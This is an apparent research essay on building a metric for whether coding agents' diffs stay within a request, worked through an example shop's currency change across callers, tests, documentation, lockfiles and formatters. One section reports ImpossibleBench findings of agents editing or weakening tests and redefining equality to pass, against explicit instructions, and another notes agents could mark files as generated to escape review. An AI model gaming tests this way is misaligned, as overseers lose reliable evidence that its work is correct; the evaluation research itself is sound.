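If a model could list the forced edits before an agent started work, a metric could compare the diff with that list, but the evidence so far is discouraging. In *A Dataset and Preliminary Study of Using GPT-5 for Code-change Impact Analysis*, Stengg, Macho and Pinzger (2025) took 40 commits from 14 Java projects and identified 192 pairs of changes in which one, the seed, had led to the other. They told GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-mini which elements the seed changes had altered, gave them a link to the code as it stood before, and asked which other elements would have to change.

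*Precision* is the share of a model's answers that were correct, and *recall* is the share of the correct elements that the model named. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low. The median for both models was 0 on all three measures, so each model named no correct elements in at least half the commits. In the best quarter of commits, GPT-5's precision was at least 0.27 and its recall at least 0.18. The models did slightly better when they could also see the text of the seed changes, but the median F1 remained 0.

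The conditions were much harder than those of an ordinary coding task. The models had to read the code on GitHub through a web search tool, and had no copy of the repository where they could search for callers or run a build. An answer counted only if it matched the element's full name exactly. GPT-5 was released in August 2025, and stronger models have appeared since. The result is a reason not to rely on a model's unaided list, but it is little evidence of how an agent performs when it can compile the program and read the errors.

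*Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis* (Stengg, Macho and Pinzger, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, combined a dependency graph with a model and used 263 commits. The graph alone, which contained only the direct neighbours of the seed changes, had an average precision of 15.8% and a recall of 23.5%. Adding three successive calls to Gemini 2.5 Flash raised these to 32.9% and 33.8%, for an F1 of 29.1%. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also an old model, and it had no access to the repository.

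The graph's low recall matters more for a scope metric. Direct neighbours included less than a quarter of the code that people had judged to be a consequence of the seed changes, partly because the graph described the program before the commit and so couldn't include anything the commit created. A scope metric can include that new code because it has both versions of the program, but it also needs to follow longer chains of links, as CodePlan did.

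Even people disagree about which edits are consequences of others. Three of the researchers independently labelled the changed elements in 100 commits as seed, impacted or unrelated. On average, 50% of the elements that either of two researchers labelled as seeds were labelled as seeds by both, compared with 51% for impacted elements and 67% for unrelated ones. Confusing a seed with its consequence would barely affect a scope score, which counts both as in scope. Confusing either with an unrelated change matters more, and the researchers still disagreed on a third of the elements that at least one of a pair had labelled unrelated.

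*Change Impact Recommendation for JavaScript* (Tavakoli and Alimadadi, 2026) shows why dependency graphs miss some links. The study tested tools that don't use language models on 50 commits from ten programs. Given the functions that a commit had changed, each tool ranked other functions to inspect. One tool looked for functions that had changed together in the past, another recorded which functions affected each other while the project's tests ran, and a third combined the two methods. Two investigators drew up the reference lists by hand.

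| Tool | Precision in the first 5 | In the first 20 | In the first 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project history | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Recorded test runs | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| Both combined | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.35 |

Tavakoli and Alimadadi don't report recall. Their reference lists contain functions worth *inspecting*, many of which may have needed no edit, so even a perfect score on this test wouldn't prove that a tool could predict forced edits. The history and the test runs led to quite different functions. Only 22% of the correct functions in the first 60 places came from both. History often revealed links that consisted only of matching text, such as a file path, an error code or the name of an event.

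In JavaScript, one function can emit a named event and another can listen for it without either calling the other. If an agent renames the event only in the first function, the second stops responding and the build reports no error. The matching edit in the second function is as necessary as an update to a caller, but a metric based on the call graph would wrongly flag it as unnecessary. A text search for the old name in both versions of the program would catch this case.

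Some newer benchmarks are closer to an agent's real situation. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026) includes a task called *edit2ripple*, in which the input is one edited file, its diff and the purpose of the change, and the goal is to find the other affected files. The answers are drawn from files that developers actually changed, and are backed by recorded relations such as shared names or closeness within the same component. Closeness helps in finding files to read, but is a weak reason to edit one. Agents with access to the code still miss places that need edits. In another *WideSWE* task, an agent applied a new requirement in both the Python and Ruby versions of the monitoring tool Sentry, but missed some of the integrations that needed it in each.

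### The three callers in the shop

E2, E3 and E4, the three updated calls of `format_price`, are forced edits, but the agent could have avoided them by giving the new argument a default value:

```python
def format_price(amount, currency="USD"):
```

With this definition, the old calls would still work and print dollars. But the owner asked for a *required* currency argument, so a default would not satisfy the request.

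The verdict is less obvious if the owner had only written "let format_price print other currencies too". Either a default or a required argument would satisfy that request. Making the argument required would add three more edits to the diff, but they would still be consequential, for the same reason as the library entry in E9. A default isn't clearly better, because a caller that the agent overlooks would go on printing dollars unnoticed, whereas a required argument would make it fail. The metric can record that a default would have made the caller edits unnecessary, and flag them only if the owner had asked the agent to leave existing calls alone. A required argument is harder to defend in a published library, because it also breaks programs that the agent can't see or repair.

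Suppose E4 is in the shop's monthly sales report, which no test runs. Reverting E4 would make the report crash the next time someone ran it, but no test would fail, so a removal test that relied on the tests alone would classify the edit as unneeded. A type checker would find the fault because it compares the arguments in the call with those in the definition. A metric for Python should therefore include a type check in its oracle, even if the project doesn't normally use one, so that edits like E4 count as forced.

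The language determines where the agent has to edit, but it may leave open what the agent writes there. E2 could be either of these lines:

```python
label = format_price(item.total, "USD")
label = format_price(item.total, order.currency)
```

Both satisfy the type checker, and reverting either one causes the same error, so the removal test doesn't distinguish between them. The first keeps the page as it was. The second prints the currency of the customer's order, which seems closer to what the owner wanted, since the complaint was that the function always printed dollars. But `format_price` only formats a number and doesn't convert it. If the shop stores its prices in dollars, the second line would list a $19.99 item at €19.99 for a German customer. In the sales report, where all the amounts might be in dollars, `"USD"` could well be right.

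The correct value depends on how the shop works, which a scope metric can't determine. The metric should accept both versions of E2, because the request made it necessary to put *some* currency there. It could still mark the line as one where the agent had a choice, since reviewers have more reason to check that line than to check the 700 lines of the Azureus rename, where the new name determined every edit.

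This freedom covers only what the forced edit needs. If the agent had written `format_price(round(item.total), order.currency)`, it would also have rounded the price to a whole number, which the forced edit didn't require. Reverting the whole line wouldn't show that the rounding was unnecessary, because the checks would fail without the currency anyway. A metric would have to replace the line with one that adds only the currency, then rerun the checks. If they pass, and nothing in the request calls for rounding, the metric should flag the rounding and accept the rest of the line.

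### Imports that appear and disappear

E5 imports the new formatting library into the file that contains `format_price`. Without it, E1 uses a name that Python can't find, and any test that calls the function fails. E5 is therefore a forced edit, but CodePlan's rules miss it because they go from a change to the code it might break, not to the code it relies on. A metric has to check both the function's callers and the imports and helper functions that E1 uses.

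Deleted imports are harder to judge. Suppose the old version of `format_price` used Python's `locale` module, the new version doesn't, and the agent deletes the line `import locale`. Many projects run a *linter*, a program that reports untidy or suspicious code. If the shop's linter rejects unused imports and every change has to pass it, the deletion is forced. If the shop has no such check and no rule about imports, nothing requires the deletion, so it would count as discretionary under the definitions, which is an awkward result.

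It makes more sense to treat the deletion as part of E1. The import existed only for code that E1 replaced, and a developer who replaces code normally removes whatever served only the old version. The same reasoning applies to the pointless check in the Linux drivers. This rule could become an excuse for removing anything that looks unused, so it should cover only code that was in use before the requested edit and became unused because of it. Searching both versions of the program for the imported name usually shows whether an import meets that condition.

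If the agent also deletes `import csv`, which nothing in the shop had used for years, that edit is a discretionary addition, even if the two imports were on neighbouring lines. The deletion would be forced, however, if a mandatory linter checked only the files a change touches. E1 would then cause the linter to check the old import for the first time, and the shop couldn't accept the change until someone deleted the line.

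An import that looks unused may still be needed. Python runs a file the first time another file imports it, and some programs import a file only to run its code, for example to register a payment method. Other files may also import the name from this one. The search therefore has to cover the whole repository, and the checks have to be rerun without the import, before a metric counts its deletion as part of E1.

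## Tests and documentation

A requested code change can break callers and imports, and it can also make parts of the tests and documentation wrong about what the code does. An outdated test fails, so somebody notices, but an outdated reference page passes every check, and nobody notices the mistake until a reader relies on it.

### Four kinds of test edit

A test makes its claims through *assertions*, lines that compare a result with an expected value and fail if the two differ. E6 rewrites two of them:

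```diff
- assert format_price(19.99) == "$19.99"
- assert format_price(5) == "$5.00"
+ assert format_price(19.99, "USD") == "$19.99"
+ assert format_price(5, "USD") == "$5.00"
```

E6 is a forced edit because the old test lines, like the old callers, leave out the currency, so no correct version of the new function could pass them.

E7 adds a test that prints prices in euros and yen. The removal test marks nearly every added test as unneeded, however useful, because removing one test can't make another fail. E7 is still an expected edit. The shop already tested this function, and E6 covers only dollars, so without E7 nothing would check the behaviour the owner asked for. Treating an established practice as a project rule is a judgement call, and a written rule would be stronger support. In a project with no tests, the same eight lines would be a discretionary addition.

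Tests for code outside the request are discretionary too. The owner might have liked a test of the shop's discount function, but the currency request didn't require one. A test of the rounding fix in E14 has the same status as E14. A test of the monthly sales report comes closer to being expected, because E4 changed a call in the report. But the shop never tested that report, so the practice that makes E7 expected doesn't apply.

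The last kind of edit is the dangerous one. Suppose the new formatting library drops the zeros from whole amounts, so that E1 prints "$5" instead of "$5.00". The second assertion in E6 fails, and the agent changes it to this:

```python
assert format_price(5, "USD") == "$5"
```

The suite now passes. If someone restores "$5.00", it fails again, so the removal test marks the edit as needed, as it does for E6. But this edit weakens the assertion so that a faulty change can pass. The removal test therefore accepts an edit that hides a bug and rejects E7, which might have caught one.

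### Which old assertions an agent may change

An old assertion may change only if the request contradicts it, meaning that no program could do everything in the request and still pass the assertion. An assertion that calls `format_price(5)` may change, because the owner made the currency required. But a program could meet the request and still print five dollars as "$5.00". The owner wanted other currencies to be possible and said nothing about how dollars should look, so if the "$5.00" assertion fails, the fault is in E1.

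The rule treats the weakened assertion differently from E9, which was judged consequential because E1 needs it. Both edits trace back to the request through E1, but E9 helps a working version of E1 run, whereas the weakened assertion is needed only because E1 doesn't work. The removal test applies only to a patch that passes, and this one passes only because the agent changed the oracle. It fails if the oracle includes the assertion about "$5.00".

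A metric should therefore run a saved copy of the old tests on the finished code. If the request contradicts a failing assertion, the metric should accept the smallest update that removes the contradiction, such as adding `"USD"` to the call. Every other assertion should stay unchanged. If one still fails, the metric should report a fault in the patch and flag any edit that hid it. The same rule applies to deleting or skipping a test, which removes all its assertions.

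Some assertions check how code works rather than what it produces. They often rely on a *mock*, a stand-in for part of a program that records how other code uses it. A test of the old `format_price` might use a mock to check that the function calls Python's `locale` module. E1 calls the new library instead, so that test fails, although another version of E1 could have kept `locale` and passed. It makes more sense to accept the update to the test, as with E9, than to forbid it under a strict reading of the rule, provided that the assertions about results still hold and a note says that the update depends on the agent's route. Such cases may become more common, as *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 36% of agents' commits to tests added mocks, compared with 26% of other such commits.

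A request can also contradict an assertion without mentioning it. If the owner had asked for prices "the way each customer's country writes them", a German customer should see "19,99 €", and an old assertion that expects "€19.99" would have to change. Somebody still has to judge whether the request contradicts the assertion, but under the rule they consider one assertion at a time, which is much easier than deciding whether a whole diff is in scope.

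### How often agents edit tests to pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, built programming tasks that no honest solution can pass. They had a language model alter each task's tests to contradict its written description, either by making one expected value wrong (the "one-off" version) or by adding an assertion that contradicts an existing one (the "conflicting" version). The researchers told the agents not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was flawed, so any pass counts as cheating.

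GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off versions of SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting versions. It passed only 2.9% of the one-off versions on LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained programming problems. These rates include every method of cheating, not only editing the tests. Some models wrote code that recognised the test's input, or redefined what "equal" means so that every comparison succeeded. GPT-5 and o3 used a mixture of methods, but the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks on which they cheated. Claude Opus 4.1 passed half of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, so it probably edited tests in around two-fifths of its attempts at them, despite an explicit instruction not to.

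That is strong evidence that these models would edit tests against orders, but weaker evidence that they weaken good tests, because the altered tests were wrong. In one example, a test from the library scikit-learn required two references to the same class to be different objects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed the assertion and added a comment explaining why the original couldn't hold. The comment was right about Python, but the edit was a violation because the user had ruled it out.

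The altered assertions also differ from the one that E6 replaces, which was true of the old program and became false because of the request. For the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues kept only altered tests that failed both on the unchanged program and on the developer's correct fix, so those tests described neither the old behaviour nor the requested one. A metric can therefore check whether an assertion failed before the agent started work. If it did, the request didn't make it outdated, and the agent should report the conflict. A later experiment, *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), used a prompt that gave the specification priority and instructed the agent to leave the contradictory test failing and explain the problem in its report.

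Some of the benchmark's altered test files also contain ordinary errors. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) left out 54 of 348 one-off and 66 of 348 conflicting SWE-bench tasks because the changed file didn't compile, used an undefined name or lacked a file it should have had. An agent that repaired such a file would have had a better excuse than one that reversed an assertion, although both had instructions not to change the tests.

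The strictest wording of the request cut GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks from 92% to 1%. The loosest prompt also forbade changes to the tests, but it told the model to "pass all tests", which was impossible on these tasks without cheating. A user who writes "make the tests pass" creates a similar pressure, and a metric shouldn't count that phrase as permission to rewrite the tests.

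Newer models seem less likely to cheat by editing tests, though the evidence is patchy. On the LiveCodeBench tasks, *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) found cheating rates of 21.7% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 2.8% for Opus 5.5 and 1.7% for Haiku 5.5, and none of the cheats left an edited test. But the high rates of test editing in *ImpossibleBench* came from the SWE-bench tasks, so this result doesn't show that newer models have stopped editing tests. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) examined cheating of all kinds on five benchmark suites and found that it generally rose from one model release to the next, until it fell with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

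Agents under less pressure may hardly do it. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), four agents worked through 504 steps of tasks that asked for new tests, and edited test files in 445 of them. No agent added a marker to skip a test, and the finished code never passed the agent's version of the tests while failing the original ones. That second check is nearly the procedure described above. In the shop, it would flag both E6 and the weakened assertion, so someone would still have to judge each flagged case by the request.

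Test changes in agents' ordinary work are harder to judge. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 472 performance fixes in which agents had changed tests. Of these, 56% added test cases, 25% modified existing ones and 19% did both, while only three removed tests. A request to make code faster gives no reason to change assertions about what the code returns, so the 44% that modified existing tests may deserve review. But that figure doesn't measure how often agents weakened tests, because a modified test may simply call the code in a new way, and most of the test files that OpenAI's Codex modified were regenerated files of expected output in a single project.

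People modify tests too. A *pull request* is a set of changes that someone submits for a project to review and accept. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that pull requests made with agents' help more often add tests, while those written by people more often modify or delete existing ones. Some of that difference could come from agents leaving outdated tests in place.

### What agents' added tests are worth

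In the Microsoft study, Goel and colleagues found that 81.5% of agents' patches on SWE-bench Verified edited a test file. The rate varied widely by model, with GPT-6 Astra editing tests in all 400 of its patches and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 45 of 367. Moran (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, found a lower rate outside benchmarks, where 49.6% of agents' pull requests that changed code also changed tests. A metric that treated every added test as surplus would mostly rank models by how many tests they write.

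Goel and colleagues used *mutation testing* to assess the quality of the added tests. They put 1,962 small artificial bugs, one at a time, into the code that agents had written for 271 tasks and recorded which sets of tests failed.

| Tests | Share of artificial bugs caught |
|---|---|
| Existing tests in the files that the agent edited | 45.6% |
| Tests that the agent added or changed | 68.1% |
| The benchmark's own tests for the task | 77.1% |

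The agents' tests did much better than the existing ones, which is partly expected because developers wrote the existing tests before the new code existed. More impressively, the agents' tests came within nine points of the task's own tests, which were designed to check the same change, and caught 102 bugs that those tests missed. A scope metric that penalized tests like E7 would therefore discourage something useful.

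Moran found that existing tests run only 27.0% of the lines that agents change in Python projects, against 61.5% in Java. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, no existing test ran any changed line. A removal test that relies only on existing tests, as E4 did, could therefore mark many necessary edits in Python projects as unneeded.

Mutation testing measures whether tests fail when the code changes, not whether the code was correct to begin with. The agents in this experiment had already solved their tasks, so tests based on what the code did usually checked for correct behavior. Tests based on faulty code can just as easily require the faulty behavior. Agents often write tests after the code. In 52.0% of the patches with test edits, every surviving test came after the last needed change to the code, and the agent saw a test fail before the fix and pass afterwards in only 8.7%.

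*FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark with harder tasks, has agents extend a feature over several stages. Agents ended 73.8% of the stages with their own tests passing. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the benchmark's hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages, so a pass on an agent's own tests is very little evidence that the code works. E7 belongs in the diff but is poor evidence that E1 is correct.

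Many tests in real pull requests may check very little. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, 2026) analysed 86,156 changes that agents made to test files and found that 80.2% contained only weak explicit checks or none. In the Microsoft results, 72.0% of test units added or belonged to a test with an assertion. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Banik's includes weak checks as well as missing ones, and a change to one line of a test may contain no assertion even when the test around it has several. The presence of a test file seems to be a poor indication of how much it checks.

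Agents' tests can also prevent the removal of unneeded code. Among patches that edited tests and contained unneeded code, 37.8% of the test units mentioned names that occurred only in that code. Goel and colleagues simulated automatic removal of unneeded code, using the agents' tests to decide what could be removed, and those tests blocked the removal of 617 of the 2,717 unneeded units. If the shop's agent had tested its rounding fix, reverting E14 would make that test fail, and E14 would look forced. The oracle for a scope metric should therefore exclude tests the agent added and use the old suite with only the updates the request required.

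### Text that the change has made false

Similarly, an agent should correct any documentation that the requested edit makes false. E8 is an expected edit under this rule because the reference page showed `format_price` with one argument and the function now requires two.

Correcting an error that was already on the page, such as a wrong description of the shop's discounts, would be a discretionary addition, and so would improving a sentence that remains true. A necessary edit and a discretionary one can fall on the same line. For example, if the old page had also misspelt the name of the first argument, it would be absurd to require the agent to keep the misspelling when it has to write out the new signature anyway.

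E8 could also be a forced edit in some projects. Python can run documentation examples as tests, and if the shop did this, the old example on the page would crash. Whether a documentation edit is forced therefore depends on the project's checks as well as on the text.

A *docstring* is a description, written inside a function, that editors and other tools show to people who use the function. If the docstring of `format_price` includes the phrase "the amount in US dollars", rewriting it is an expected edit, even though the change would be among E1's lines. Adding docstrings to the neighbouring functions would be discretionary. A short comment that explains newly written code is part of that code, and judging it separately does little to improve a metric.

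Older comments are easier to miss because they can be far from the edit. Suppose `invoice.py` contains these lines:

```python
# format_price always starts with a dollar sign, so drop it
amount = format_price(total, order.currency)[1:]
```

The code removes the first character of the price. The requested change makes the comment false. It also means the code would delete the first digit of the amount when a currency's symbol follows the number. Correcting only the comment would leave this more serious fault in place. An outdated comment is sometimes the best clue that the code next to it relied on the old behaviour.

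Searching for `format_price` in comments and documentation would find this case, and a reader or a model could then decide whether each sentence is still true. But it would miss text that describes the function's behaviour without naming it. For example, the shop's help page might state that all prices are in US dollars. That remains true if E2 passes `"USD"` but may become false if E2 passes `order.currency`, so whether the page needs an edit depends on a choice the agent made in a different file.

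Changelogs are different because they describe the past. An entry from last year that introduced `format_price` as printing dollars is still true of last year's version, so an agent that changed it would falsify the record. Without an entry for the new argument, the changelog is incomplete but still accurate, so an agent needs to add one only if the project's rules or practice call for it.

A new explanatory file rarely meets the condition. The agent could have added a three-page guide to the shop's currencies, but no existing text would have been false without it. Such a guide is an optional addition, however good it is, unless the project requires one for each new feature.

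### What it costs to leave these edits out

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has run two studies comparing automatic scores with the standards of a project's reviewers. Both are relevant to whether anyone minds when expected edits are missing.

In METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. On average, it passed the developers' tests, which it couldn't see, in 38% of its runs. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the resulting pull requests and judged that none was ready to merge into the project.

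| Fault | Failed the developers' tests (11) | Passed them (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Linting, formatting or type problems | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

The four pull requests in the right-hand column passed the developers' tests but still weren't finished. All four lacked adequate tests, and three had documentation faults. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make such a pull request ready, while the original tasks had taken people about 1.3 hours.

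This is the most direct evidence that leaving out expected edits has consequences, but it comes from very few pull requests and a model that was already old by 2026. METR points out that both projects have unusually high standards for tests and documentation. Every pull request also had at least three of the five kinds of fault, so the study can't show that adding the tests would have made any of them acceptable. The documentation category also combines pages that had become false with pages that nobody had written, and under the rule above only the first kind always requires an edit.

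The second study, published by METR in March 2026, is larger and used maintainers, the people who decide what a project accepts. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 pull requests that AI models had written for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore expressed the models' results as a share of that human baseline. Even after this adjustment, the models' merge rate was about 24 percentage points below their automated test score.

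Missing tests and documentation don't explain those 24 points. METR told the maintainers to ignore their usual requirements for tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write any, so the gap includes no penalty for a missing E7. The maintainers rejected patches for reasons that included not solving the problem, breaking something else, and poor quality, a category that covered both verbose code and failures to follow the project's standards. Some of the rejected patches may have contained too much rather than too little. The study supports the broader point that a patch can pass the tests and still be unacceptable.

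*Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) found that projects merged agents' pull requests at largely similar rates with and without tests. This suggests that many projects will accept a change without a new test. It doesn't show that tests make no difference, because pull requests with tests also tended to be larger, and a small correction may not need any. A metric should therefore count a missing E7 against the agent only where the project normally tests such changes. It should count a missing E8 in any project, because the omission leaves a false statement in the documentation.

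## Lockfiles, generated files and formatting: edits made by tools

The agent wrote the shop's caller, test and documentation edits, but tools wrote E10, E11 and E12. A package manager updated the lockfile, a generator rewrote the type stub, and a formatter changed the layout of `invoice.py`. These three edits make up 83 of the diff's 114 lines. Some of those lines follow from the currency request, but the tools would have changed the others whenever someone ran them.

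The removal test is poor at separating necessary tool edits from unrequested ones. Reverting part of a lockfile by hand can leave it inconsistent, so a check may fail for a reason unrelated to the request. *Cargo.toml vs Cargo.lock*, a page from the manual for the programming language Rust, advises against editing a lockfile by hand. With formatting, the test marks every change as unneeded unless the oracle includes a formatting check, because the code does the same thing in either layout.

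Goel and colleagues counted lockfiles as configuration, and their main score covers only code. They identified formatting changes in Python by checking whether the program's structure stayed the same. That check would classify all 38 lines of E12 as formatting, but it wouldn't separate the 2 lines that had to change because a call got longer from the 36 that already needed reformatting.

### What a lockfile records

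*The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers* (Gamage, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compares the lockfiles of seven package managers. All seven record the exact version of every library, including those that other libraries need. Six also store checksums, short codes computed from a package's contents, so that a later install can detect an altered package.

The number of lines a new library adds to a lockfile depends on the package manager. Gradle, a Java tool, uses a single line for each library. npm's *package-lock.json* documentation lists many fields for each JavaScript package, including version, download address, checksum, licence, dependencies and funding details. Adding one line to an npm project file can therefore add dozens of necessary lines to the lockfile.

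The shop uses Poetry, a package manager for Python. Of the nine lines in E10 that concern the new formatting library, eight describe the library itself. The ninth is a hash, a code that Poetry computes from the requirements in the project file, so it changes whenever those requirements change.

The other 32 lines of E10 bump the versions of unrelated libraries. A package manager doesn't have to do this when someone adds a library. Rust's *Dependency Resolution* explains that Cargo, Rust's package manager, keeps the recorded versions if it can. When the project file changes, Cargo chooses a version for the library concerned and makes further updates only if that library brings new requirements. The separate command `cargo update` tries to update everything by default. If the user names a library, Cargo updates only that library and any of its dependencies that have to change with it, according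 to Rust's *cargo update*.

Cargo's documentation implies that an agent adding a Rust library has no reason to update unrelated ones. Gamage and colleagues describe Cargo differently, saying that it ignores the lockfile during a build unless the user adds an option, but the documentation is the better guide on this point.

In Poetry, `poetry update` moves every library to the newest release the project file allows. `poetry lock` did the same by default in version 1, but since version 2 it has kept the versions already in the lockfile. The shop's agent added the library to the project file and then ran `poetry update`, so the 32 bumps are a side effect of its choice of command. They could still affect the shop, because each bump replaces code the shop runs.

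### When an outdated lockfile stops the build

Whether a lockfile edit is forced or merely expected depends on what the package manager does when the lockfile and the project file disagree. Gamage and colleagues found large differences:

| Package manager | Language | What happens if the two files disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Poetry | Python | The install fails |
| Pipenv | Python | Pipenv updates the lockfile, or fails with `--deploy` |
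| npm | JavaScript | `npm install` updates the lockfile, `npm ci` fails |
| pnpm | JavaScript | pnpm updates the lockfile, or fails with `--frozen-lockfile` |
| Cargo | Rust | Cargo updates the lockfile, or fails with `--locked` |
| Gradle | Java | The build fails, if the project uses lockfiles |
| Go | Go | The build fails |

E9 added the library to the project file. The shop uses Poetry, so the install would then fail without E10's 9 lines, which makes them forced. With Pipenv's default settings, the install would succeed without them, and they would be expected edits because they keep an existing file accurate.

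Developers run `npm install` while they work, but automatic test systems often use `npm ci`, which is designed never to write to `package.json` or the lockfile. If the two files disagree, `npm ci` stops with an error and instructions to update the lockfile with `npm install`. If an agent forgets to update the lockfile, its tests may therefore pass on one machine while the project's automatic checks fail on another.

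In Go 1.11, most commands automatically rewrote the project file, `go.mod`, whenever it was inconsistent. Since version 1.16, most commands instead stop with an error if `go.mod` or the checksum file, `go.sum`, needs an update. One of Go's tests checks that the error message recommends `go mod tidy`, a command that makes the necessary changes.

Some Go projects also keep copies of their libraries in a folder called `vendor`. The command that fills the folder writes a list of the copied libraries and their versions. According to Go's module reference, a build that uses the folder fails if `go.mod` has changed since the command last ran. Adding a one-line requirement to `go.mod` can therefore force an agent to add thousands of lines of third-party code.

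Agents sometimes leave out edits of this kind. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports that agents often changed a program's code without making the corresponding changes to project-wide configuration files. Leaving out a lockfile update is an omission only if the repository contains a lockfile. Gamage and colleagues found one in 81.4% of 4,859 open-source projects, but the share ranged from 99.7% for Go to 0.9% for Gradle. An agent that commits a lockfile to a project without one has made a discretionary addition.

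### Files that a program writes from other files

E11 changes 4 lines of a type-stub file:

```diff
- def format_price(amount: float) -> str: ...
+ def format_price(
+     amount: float,
+     currency: str,
+ ) -> str: ...
```

When a stub and a source file describe the same code, type checkers use the stub. The old stub declares one argument, so a checker would report the updated calls in E2, E3 and E4 as errors. E11 is therefore a forced edit if the oracle includes a type check. Otherwise it is an expected edit, because the old stub gives the wrong signature.

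Programs that exchange data over a network often rely on generated code too. With Protocol Buffers, a system from Google, developers describe each message in a short file, and a compiler writes the code that packs and unpacks it. If the shop added a `currency` field to the message it sends to its warehouse, the description would grow by one line. The generated Python file contains a compact copy of the description and records where each message starts and ends. Adding a field shifts the positions of later messages, so it can change lines about messages the developer didn't edit.

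A *snapshot* is a file of recorded output that a test compares with the program's current output. When developers change the output on purpose, they run a command to record it again. In Jest, a common JavaScript test tool, a single option re-records every snapshot that no longer matches.

Many projects mark generated files. The Go convention is a comment, near the top of the file, that begins with "Code generated" and ends with "DO NOT EDIT". If a project gives files the `linguist-generated` attribute, GitHub hides their changes in a pull request until a reviewer opens them.

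Neither marker proves that a generator produced the file's current contents. An agent can edit a marked file by hand, or mark an ordinary file so that a quick review skips its changes. A metric should use the markers that were present before the agent started to find the files whose generators must be rerun. Exempting marked files from scoring would leave both cases undetected.

### How a formatter spreads a small edit

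gofmt, the standard formatter for Go, aligns neighbouring declarations in columns. A new field with a long name therefore moves the text beside it:

```diff
  type Price struct {
-     Amount   int
-     Currency string
+     Amount       int
+     Currency     string
+     RoundingMode string
  }
```

Two of the three changed lines differ only in spacing, and the new field caused both changes. Most diff tools can ignore spacing, which would hide these changes. But a metric can't ignore spacing in every language, because the spaces at the start of a Python line determine which block of code it belongs to.

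Black, a formatter for Python, and Prettier, which people use mainly for JavaScript, normally process whole files. The shop uses Black, which by default allows 88 characters in a line. E3 is a call in `invoice.py`, and the new argument lengthened its line from 80 characters to 96, so Black split it:

```diff
-     summary_line = build_line(customer.name, format_price(order.total_with_tax))
+     summary_line = build_line(
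+         customer.name, format_price(order.total_with_tax, order.currency)
+     )
```

One of these changed lines is E3, and the other two belong to E12. In the same run, Black changed 36 older lines elsewhere in the file, for example by replacing single quotation marks with double ones.

Some tools format only the changed lines. Darker applies Black's style to the parts of a file that differ from the last commit, Black itself can format a chosen range of lines, and `git clang-format` formats changed lines in C and C++. These tools may still adjust a few neighbouring lines, since a formatter must work on complete statements. With such a tool, E12 would probably have had only its 2 necessary lines.

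### Running the tool on both versions

An evaluator can separate these consequences from *tool drift*, the changes a tool would have made even without the request, by running the tool twice with the same version and settings. The first run starts from A, the repository before the agent started, and produces T(A). The second starts from B, the same repository with the agent's edits but before the tool ran, and produces T(B).

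```
tool drift   = what differs between A and T(A)
consequences = what differs between T(A) and T(B), apart from the agent's own edits
```

For E12, the metric compares Black's output on the original `invoice.py` with its output on the version that contains E3. Black changes 36 lines of the original. The two outputs differ in three lines, one of which is E3 itself, so the other two are consequences of E3.

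For E11, running the stub generator on the original repository changes nothing, because the stub was already up to date. Running it on the changed repository changes 4 lines, all of them consequences of the change to the repository. For E10, `poetry update` makes the 32 version bumps in both repositories, but adds the 9 lines for the new library only in the changed one.

| Edit | Lines the tool changes in the original | Further lines caused by the agent's edits | Verdict |
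|---|---|---|---|
| E10 | 32 | 9 | 9 forced, 32 drift |
| E11 | 0 | 4 | 4 forced |
| E12 | 36 | 2 | 2 expected, 36 drift |

Drift accounts for 68 of the diff's 114 lines, or 60%. The metric should flag these lines, since nobody requested them and the request didn't cause them. A separate label makes sense because the agent can easily fix them. It can restore the old lockfile and add the library with a command that leaves the other versions alone, then restore the old layout of `invoice.py` and format only the call.

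E12's 2 lines count as required only if the shop wants its code in Black's style. If the shop had never used a formatter and the agent had chosen Black on its own, all 38 lines would be discretionary.

Lockfiles need one more check, because a version bump can have two causes. Suppose `poetry update` moves a date library from 2.1 to 2.4, and the new formatting library requires at least 2.3. The two-run test labels the bump drift because it appears in both runs, but the shop couldn't have kept 2.1 with the new library. Adding the formatting library to the original lockfile with a conservative command can reveal such cases. If that command also has to move the date library, some bump was necessary, but perhaps not the one to 2.4.

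### When a check demands the old formatting too

If the shop's mandatory checks ran Black on every file that a change touches, the 36 lines of old formatting would be harder to classify, because they would be both drift and forced edits. E3 has to touch `invoice.py`, so the shop couldn't accept the currency change until someone had reformatted the whole file.

The metric should accept them in that case, because the agent can't satisfy both the request and the check any other way. It should still list them separately from the 2 lines that the longer call caused, so that a reviewer can spend less time on them. An agent can help by putting the changes to old formatting in a separate commit.

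This exception shouldn't apply if the check covers the whole repository and was already failing because of other files, since reformatting `invoice.py` wouldn't make it pass. It also shouldn't apply if the agent had touched the file only to add an unrequested null check, because the 36 lines would then be as discretionary as the null check.

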